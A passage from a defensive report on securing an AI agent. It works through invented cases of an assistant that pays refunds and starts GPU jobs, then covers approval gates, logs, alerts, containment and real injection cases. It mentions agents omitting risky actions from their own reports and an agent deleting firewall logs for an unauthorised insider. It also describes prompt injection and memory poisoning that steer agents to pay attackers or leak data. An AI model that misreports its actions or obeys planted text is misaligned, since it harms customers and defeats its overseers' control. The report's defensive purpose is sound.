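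Resampling does not give a useful confidence interval for the attack success rate when no attack in the test succeeds. Every resample then also contains zero successes, so the interval runs from zero to zero, and *Cortex* warns against reading that as certainty. An exact binomial bound is better in this case.

In this invented example, Ana runs 60 independent attacks for each of three effects, each attack on a different task. The ranges use the exact bound for results of zero and the Wilson interval for the other result.

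| Effect Ana doesn't want | Trials with an attempted call | Trials with a completed effect | 95% range for completed effects | Same action for an authorised requester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gets a refund | 21 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0–4.9% | 57 of 60 |
| Carla's false rule enters memory | 9 of 60 | 3 of 60 | 1.7–13.7% | 58 of 60 |
| Carla gets a GPU job | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0–4.9% | 12 of 60 |

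The two zeros in the column for completed effects mean different things. The model gave in to Ben in about a third of the trials, and a check outside the model stopped every refund, so the zero is no reason for Ana to loosen that check. Carla got no GPU jobs, but engineers entitled to them got theirs only 12 times out of 60. Ana should find out why before she credits the defences with stopping Carla, and repeat the test once the assistant can handle legitimate requests.

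## Approvals, monitoring and incidents in running systems

Once Ana's assistant is in use, people will attack it in ways her tests didn't cover. She therefore needs ways to hold back its riskiest actions and to find and undo actions that still go wrong.

### Separating a proposal from its execution

An assistant that drafts refunds doesn't also need the power to pay them. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes a survey of agents in network and IT operations. The survey recommends a "propose-commit split", in which the model can look things up and draft a change but can't carry it out. A gate that the model has no authority over checks every change against written policy and conditions that must always hold. The gate requires a person's approval for changes that could do a lot of damage, and it applies changes in stages so that staff can reverse them.

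At Ana's company, a proposal would be a short record of a $60 refund, listing the account, the claim and the employee who requested it. The gate, not the assistant, holds the credential for the payment system, so the assistant can't pay anyone directly, however Carla words her email. The gate can also authorise each call.

The split also lets a proposal wait for a person's decision, whereas a simple check can only allow or block a call. This helps with unusual payments, such as $30 to apologise for a late delivery. The assistant can draft the payment and a manager can approve it, without anyone first adding a category for apologies.

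The approval must cover exactly what the gate executes. If the assistant could change the account number after the manager approved the payment, the approval would be worthless, so the gate should cancel an approval whenever any value changes. It should also build the approval screen from the values in the call and the trusted record of who requested the payment, and leave out the assistant's argument for it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, counts misplaced trust in agents among its ten main risks for agentic applications. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post introducing the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that polished explanations have misled people into approving harmful actions.

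### Which actions need a person

Suppose the assistant proposes 200 actions a day. If a person spends one minute on each, the review takes three hours and 20 minutes, and one minute is barely enough to open the claim behind a refund. At five minutes each, the review would take more than 16 hours, enough to fill two people's working days.

Ana has to choose which actions to review. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other security agencies, recommends classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Ana should also consider who benefits from an action, because a hijacked GPU job can be of ordinary size and wrong only because an outsider gains from it.

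In this invented example, she sorts a day's 200 proposals as follows:

| Proposed action | Per day | Can Ana undo it? | Who benefits | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply or flag an email | 120 | Yes | Customers and staff | Runs it |
| Save a note | 45 | Yes | Varies | Runs it and records the note's origin |
| Refund an approved claim | 20 | Rarely | A customer whose claim staff have checked | Checks the claim and pays |
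| Refund without an approved claim | 4 | Rarely | A customer | Asks a person |
| GPU job for a listed company project | 6 | No | The company | Checks the budget and runs it |
| GPU job described in outside text | 1 | No | Possibly an outsider | Asks a person |
| Change to standing instructions or scheduled jobs | 4 | Yes, but not its effects on later tasks | Varies | Asks a person |

A person reviews nine proposals, which takes 45 minutes at five minutes each. Refunds for approved claims don't need a second review, because support staff have already examined each claim and ordinary code can confirm that the payment matches it.

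Whether an action needs review can depend on how much money it involves. Ana might set the gate to allow apology payments of up to $10 without review, as long as they total no more than $50 a day.

Whether a large payment needs review shouldn't depend on the model's confidence. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They would send high-impact actions to a person whatever the confidence score, and let low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. Amazon sells security products, but the advice is sound because a persuasive email can raise a model's confidence as well as change its decision.

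### How carefully people review

Approval is useful only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. In August 2026, the US standards institute NIST published *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on agents' identities. According to the Japanese @IT article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post warns that people who see frequent approval requests may start to accept them by reflex. NIST compares this to the fatigue that leads people to confirm login prompts without reading them. Heavy reliance on approvals can also weaken accountability, because the record shows that a person agreed to an action they may never have considered.

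This argument by analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how often people approve harmful requests from agents. All 15 readers in the study by Kao and colleagues missed the planted instructions, but they weren't looking for attacks. A person whose job is to approve payments should do better, though the study doesn't show by how much.

The best design depends on this unknown rate. Suppose that *b* harmful proposals arrive, the rules send a share *s* of them to a person, and the person catches a share *c* of those. Review then stops

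*b* · *s* · *c*

of them. If Ana sends everything to a person, *s* is 1, but an overloaded reviewer might catch only 30%. Out of 100 harmful proposals, review would stop 30. If her rules send 80% of the harmful proposals to someone who has time to catch 70%, review would stop 56. With these invented catch rates, selective review is worse only if the rules pick out fewer than 43% of the harmful proposals.

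Ana can estimate *c* by adding test proposals that should be rejected to the queue, with the gate set never to execute them. If staff catch 14 of 20, the 95% Wilson interval is 48% to 85%. That range is wide, but she could still tell whether staff are approving nearly everything.

NIST's post also describes an alternative in which people approve a "flight plan" before the agent starts work. The plan sets out which actions are permitted, and software stops the agent if it goes beyond them. This greatly reduces the number of approval prompts and suits refunds. Like fixed policies, and for the same reason, it is less suited to open-ended work.

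### Records for actions that broke no rule

The payment system's log of Carla's refund shows that the assistant paid $150 and had permission to do so. Every proper refund leaves the same entry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and gets the agent to approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the payments, which delays detection.

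To find such cases, Ana needs four facts about each action: who originally requested it, where the instruction came from, who benefits and what resources were spent. The payment system either doesn't record these facts or doesn't connect them.

| | Ben's refund | Carla's refund | Carla's training job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requester | Ben, an engineer | A support employee | An engineer who asked for help with the mailbox |
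| Source of the instruction | Ben's message | A note based on Carla's email | Carla's email |
| Beneficiary | A customer | Carla | Carla |
| Resources spent | $180 | $150 | 4 GPU-hours |
| What gives it away | Engineers may not request refunds | Carla wrote the rule that got her paid | No company project matches the job |

A single log field is rarely enough to identify fraud. An honest customer also writes the email that leads to her own refund, so Ana can't treat every match between source and beneficiary as fraud and has to compare the entry with the record of approved claims. The log doesn't show that Ben's customer is his friend, but his role is enough to raise the alarm.

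Tracing who gave the agent its authority would not be enough either. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a NIST project on logs that link an action to the agent's identity and then to the person who gave it permission. Such logs would expose Ben, but for Carla's refund they would lead to the support employee, who did nothing wrong. Ana needs the provenance labels on the assistant's notes to get from the employee's request to Carla's email.

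The assistant must not be able to change these records. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an agent installs security updates, and a malicious insider asks it to clean up the firewall logs at the same time. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the privileged IT group. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. The harness should also write the log entries itself, since agents often leave risky actions out of their own reports.

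A complete log can be hard to use. The agencies note that long chains of reasoning and repeated context make logs very large, and much of the content has little value for oversight. Ana could keep the four facts for every action in a small table that is quick to search, and store the full prompts and tool results separately for a shorter time. The full text also contains customers' messages, so it needs its own access rules.

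### Alerts and their baseline

An alert for unusual behaviour compares an agent's current activity with its normal activity, so it needs a record of normal use. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning the alerts, starting with the riskiest agents. Records of human behaviour are a poor substitute. For example, a coding agent can run many processes at once, which a system tuned to human users would classify as abnormal.

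As Help Net Security points out, the riskiest agents are already running while Ana collects the baseline data. An attack during that month could also become part of the baseline and look normal afterwards. A new model or tool may change the assistant's behaviour enough that she needs new data. Rules that need no baseline can cover these gaps. For example, she can have the harness raise an alert from the first day whenever an engineer asks for a refund.

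Even a good baseline misses small thefts. Suppose the assistant pays an average of 20 refunds a day, and refunds occur independently. The standard deviation is then √20, or about 4.5. If Ana sets the alert at three standard deviations above the mean, it goes off at 34 refunds. Carla could get one extra $150 refund every day, raising the average to 21, and collect $4,500 in 30 days without setting it off.

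Counting refunds per customer would expose someone who repeatedly receives false refunds within a few days, because few customers get refunds two days in a row, but it would miss an isolated false refund. Help Net Security makes the same point about agents in IT operations, where an attack through a ticket or log entry looks like ordinary work that went wrong.

Ana could have another model search the logs for actions that make no sense. This may catch cases that counts miss, but the logs contain Carla's emails, so Carla can try to influence the reviewing model too. The survey of IT operations describes attackers who alter logs and metrics to steer the agents that read them. If the reviewing model can raise alerts but can't cancel them, an attacker who fools it can at most hide an action from that one check.

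### Containing a compromised assistant

When an alert shows that Carla has received three refunds in a week, Ana doesn't yet know what else the assistant has done for her. She should work in this order:

1. **Stop new actions.** Ana revokes the assistant's credentials, ends its sessions and disables its tools. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend acting on identity, network, tools and data at the same time, which includes blocking outgoing traffic and restricting access to data.
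2. **Stop work already under way.** A GPU job or a scheduled task may have its own credentials and keep running after the assistant has lost its own. Ana cancels these jobs, along with any helper agents and unpaid refunds.
3. **Save the evidence.** She copies the memory, the logs and the list of jobs before changing them.
4. **Restore the memory.** She goes back to a version from before Carla's email, or removes Carla's note and everything the assistant derived from it. The backup has to be in storage that the assistant's credentials can't reach.
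5. **Check the repair.** She repeats the attack on a copy of the restored assistant. If it fails, she turns the tools back on one at a time.

The last step resembles one of ten voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies recommend confirming that containment has succeeded before agents resume work.

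The first step may have to be automatic. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Rittenhouse and Johnson suggest circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set threshold. But an attacker can then shut down the assistant by deliberately making it cross the threshold. Ana can limit the disruption by suspending only the refund tool, or only tasks that involve the sender in question, until a person reviews the case.

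Restoring the memory doesn't recover refunds that have already been paid. The gate could hold each refund for 24 hours so that Ana could cancel it after an alert. Honest customers would then wait a day longer, so she might use the delay only for new accounts or larger amounts.

### Manipulated products

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that the security company Manifold Security demonstrated in July 2026. The user has given the assistant permission to read their Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The assistant has nine built-in tasks, which it starts when the user clicks. It doesn't check whether a person made the click, so another browser extension can forge one with six lines of code and make the assistant read the user's private data.

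The software around the model mistakes another program for the user, so this attack can work even on a model that ignores every planted instruction. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user has turned on "Act without asking" mode, because the assistant then reads the data silently. A repair has to verify that a person made the click. Ana's approval screen needs the same check, since an approval offers no protection if another program can forge it.

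The attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac, described earlier, instead used planted text and the app's legitimate permissions to save memories and communicate over the internet. Restricting which servers the app could contact would have stopped the user's conversations from leaking even with the false memory in place.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues connect several more products to OWASP's list. In the EchoLeak case, hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. They cite Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, as a case of legitimate tools put to destructive use, and an attack on Google's Gemini as an example of memory poisoning. They call these risks the "lived experience" of early users, but their post doesn't separate researchers' demonstrations from attacks that harmed someone, so the cases are good evidence that real products were vulnerable but give little indication of how much anyone lost.

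The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face did have a victim, but no outsider had manipulated the OpenAI agents that carried it out.

Data leaks like EchoLeak need a single agent that has access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Rittenhouse and Johnson warn against this combination. An owner who removes any one of the three closes most routes for stealing data. Doing so wouldn't stop Carla's refund, because the assistant can pay her without sending her any data.

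### Injections on the public web

Demonstrations can't show how often attackers try prompt injection. In April 2026, Google reported a search for injections in Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers first searched for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Gemini then classified each passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. These extra steps were needed because most of the matching phrases came from articles about prompt injection.

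Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to add context to summaries or recommend their business. Others wanted to keep agents away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading, a simple form of resource exhaustion. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make the agent delete the user's files. Most of the malicious injections looked like experiments by individuals and were less sophisticated than the attacks in published research.

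Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that rate the number would triple in a year, but three months is a short period to extrapolate from. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the increase could amount to only a few more. The study also counts attempts and doesn't measure whether any agent followed the injected instructions.

The search probably missed the attacks that would worry Ana most. Common Crawl has little social media and no private email, and the first filter looked for known phrases, none of which appear in Carla's false refund rule. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that people are planting instructions for agents on ordinary websites, mostly crude ones so far. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint published real-world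 evidence of such attacks in the same week.

### What official guidance adds

Six agencies from five countries published the joint guidance on 1 May 2026, with the Australian Signals Directorate listed first. CISA (2026) announced it in the United States. Beyond access control, the agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions, continuous monitoring, tested incident procedures and ways to return to a known good state. They also advise introducing agents gradually and giving them more autonomy only after evaluation.

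The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Ana's assistant probably falls outside that limit, because it reads customers' messages and pays out money. She could follow the advice by restricting the assistant to writing drafts, but it would then be much less useful. The agencies also recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy. This can add useful protection, but attackers have fooled reviewing models too, so the second agent shouldn't authorise payments.

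OWASP's list helps owners think of risks they might overlook. Its second entry, which is close to this report's subject, covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The list also introduces "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege. For example, Ana could leave the refund permission unchanged but stop the assistant from starting refunds on its own during a heartbeat or a scheduled job.

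Besides giving advice, NIST promotes industry-led standards and open protocols for agents through its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. US agencies now call AI "super intelligence" under a 2026 executive order, so searches for NIST's recent documents may need that term. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commenters on agent security agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

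*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, contains NIST's most specific proposals. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten tenets. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and temporary access that the owner can revoke. People should become involved as the stakes rise, and the agent's actions should go into a record that it can't alter. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes several of these measures together, including access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

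The tenets focus on identity and authority, so they help more against Ben than against Carla's false rule. The ten incident practices that NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA don't fill this gap, because they cover agents that act without instruction during training and evaluation. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises NIST's guidance for leaving victims exposed.

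NIST also plans to revise its general guide to handling security incidents. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering one part for cyberattacks on AI systems and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Carla's refund would fit both, since an outsider caused it but the payment system worked correctly and the assistant stayed within its permissions.
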